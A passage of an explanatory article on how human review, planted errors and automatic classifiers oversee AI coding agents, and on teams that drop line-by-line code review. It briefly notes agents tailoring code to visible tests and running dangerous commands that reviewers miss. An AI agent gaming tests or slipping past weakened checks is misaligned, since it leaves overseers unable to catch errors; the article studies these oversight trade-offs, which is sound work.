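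Sign-off probably works better when checking is easy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people examined AI output more when this took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. It also warns that a human reviewer may see too little, be brought in too late or lack the authority to stop the work. A senior engineer reviewing a change to refund code, for example, would learn more from a list of refunds that differ from customers' payments than from 500 changed lines. Google Cloud describes a team that gives reviewers an AI-written summary of each change and its risks. This saves time, but could make reviewers less likely to notice anything the summary omits.

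Companies could also plant harmless errors to keep people alert. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, adding ten fakes per 1,000 would give an attentive user something to catch about every 90 prompts. Anthropic planted a dangerous command only to measure attention. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did better after feedback, but their alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade quickly, so a company would probably have to keep planting errors. People might also learn to recognise the fakes.

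### Teams that stopped reading every line

Some organisations have decided that people should no longer read every change. In the survey Kerner reports, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the company's average change grew by 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. Yet developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review, or less than three hours in a 40-hour week, according to earlier research cited in Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026).

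Meta sorts changes by risk. Routine, low-risk changes can go through with minimal human involvement, while riskier ones go to suitable reviewers. The Claude Code team works similarly. These policies follow the formula as long as the sorting is accurate, but a dangerous change that the system labels routine may get no human check.

OpenAI went further and made human review optional for an experimental product. InfoQ (2026) reports that a small team of engineers built a beta version of about a million lines over five months without writing any of the code by hand. According to OpenAI, Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents for reviews and revises the code until they all approve it.

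The security software company StrongDM gave one three-person team the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes the checks the team used instead. They wrote scenarios of what users would do and often stored them where the coding agents couldn't see them, so the agents couldn't tailor the code to the test. They also built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, which let them run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching real accounts. They then estimated the share of runs in which the software would have satisfied the user.

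Willison admires the method but says security software is the last thing he would expect people to build from unreviewed code. He also doubts the economics. StrongDM suggested spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, or about $20,000 a month. At $100 an hour, that daily $1,000 would buy ten hours of human review, though the AI spending also covers writing the code. Willison's account shows that a team can work this way, but it doesn't show how safe the method is because he gives no figures on how many defects reached customers.

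Supporters of less code review say people should judge the work earlier. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* proposes that they review specifications, plans and acceptance criteria instead of 500-line changes. An O'Reilly article notes that hardly anyone inspects the machine code a compiler produces, and expresses doubt that code review has ever been worth the effort. The comparison with compilers is weak because agents rarely get a specification as precise as the one a compiler follows.

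Critics quoted in Aviator's *I said code review was dead* object that if an agent writes both the code and the tests, the problem has only moved from the code to the tests. StrongDM's hidden scenarios partly address this, but they can't cover situations nobody imagined. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on 22 incidents in one system that runs LLM agents. People noticed about 70% of them by looking at the system as a user would. Tests caught almost none, but this understates their value, because an error that a test catches early never becomes an incident. Later audits would have blocked 87% of repeated errors but prevented no new kinds. These findings don't support reading every line of code, since people found the problems by looking at what the system produced.

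*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither testing agents beforehand nor reviewing their output is enough, and that people must supervise agents while they run. This argument applies more to agents that act on live systems than to agents that write code for later release. Even for live systems, the results from permission prompts suggest that real-time supervision needs a better method than constant requests for approval.

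Dropping human review can also make errors harder to repair. AAIF, a foundation for agent software, reports that the care-referral company A Place for Mom merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months with the help of a ten-stage review process run by AI agents. One of the company's principal engineers warns of "comprehension debt", where an engineer can deliver in two hours what used to take two days but may not understand it well enough to fix it at 2 a.m. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the Claude Code team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. If a failure then takes longer to repair, a team that saves on checking (c) has increased the loss from an error (L).

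The right amount of review depends on the project. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can accept many more errors because few of them would hurt anyone.

### Do people relax further when a tool adds a check?

An automatic check may lead people to pay even less attention, which would cancel some of its benefit. If the automatic check catches a share *a* of the errors and a person then catches a share *h* of the rest, together they catch *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h* of all errors.

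| Person alone | Automatic check | Person after relaxing | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 89% | 0% | 89% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| 95% | 89% | 0% | 89% |

When there is an automatic check, a person who was catching few errors loses little by checking less, but a careful checker who does the same can end up worse off, particularly if the automatic check is mediocre.

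Experiments show that people do check less carefully when they have AI help. When their AI tool missed a cancer, the British breast screening readers were less likely to find it than when they had read without the tool. In the meal experiment, people given AI explanations did much worse than people without AI when the AI was wrong, but better overall because it was usually right. Neither experiment involved coding agents.

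The evidence on coding agents is mostly anecdotal. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed, and a manager at Garner Health says that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature. Their accounts are evidence that people watch their agents less, but not that more harm results.

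Users would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit Anthropic measured. Its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, so users would have to let their agents attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before as many got through. Flagged sessions from real use also contained less serious harm in auto mode, even with the effects of any lost care included, though users had chosen the mode themselves.

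Giving an agent more access could do more damage than checking its actions less closely. Suppose an engineer approves actions by hand in an environment where an error could cost $500. If p is 0.5% and she misses 86% of errors, the average loss is $2.15 per action. She then turns on the automatic check and, feeling safer, gives the agent access to a system where an error could cost $50,000. The check misses only 11% of errors, but the average loss rises to $27.50 per action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns against a similar mistake, noting that broad permission rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard".
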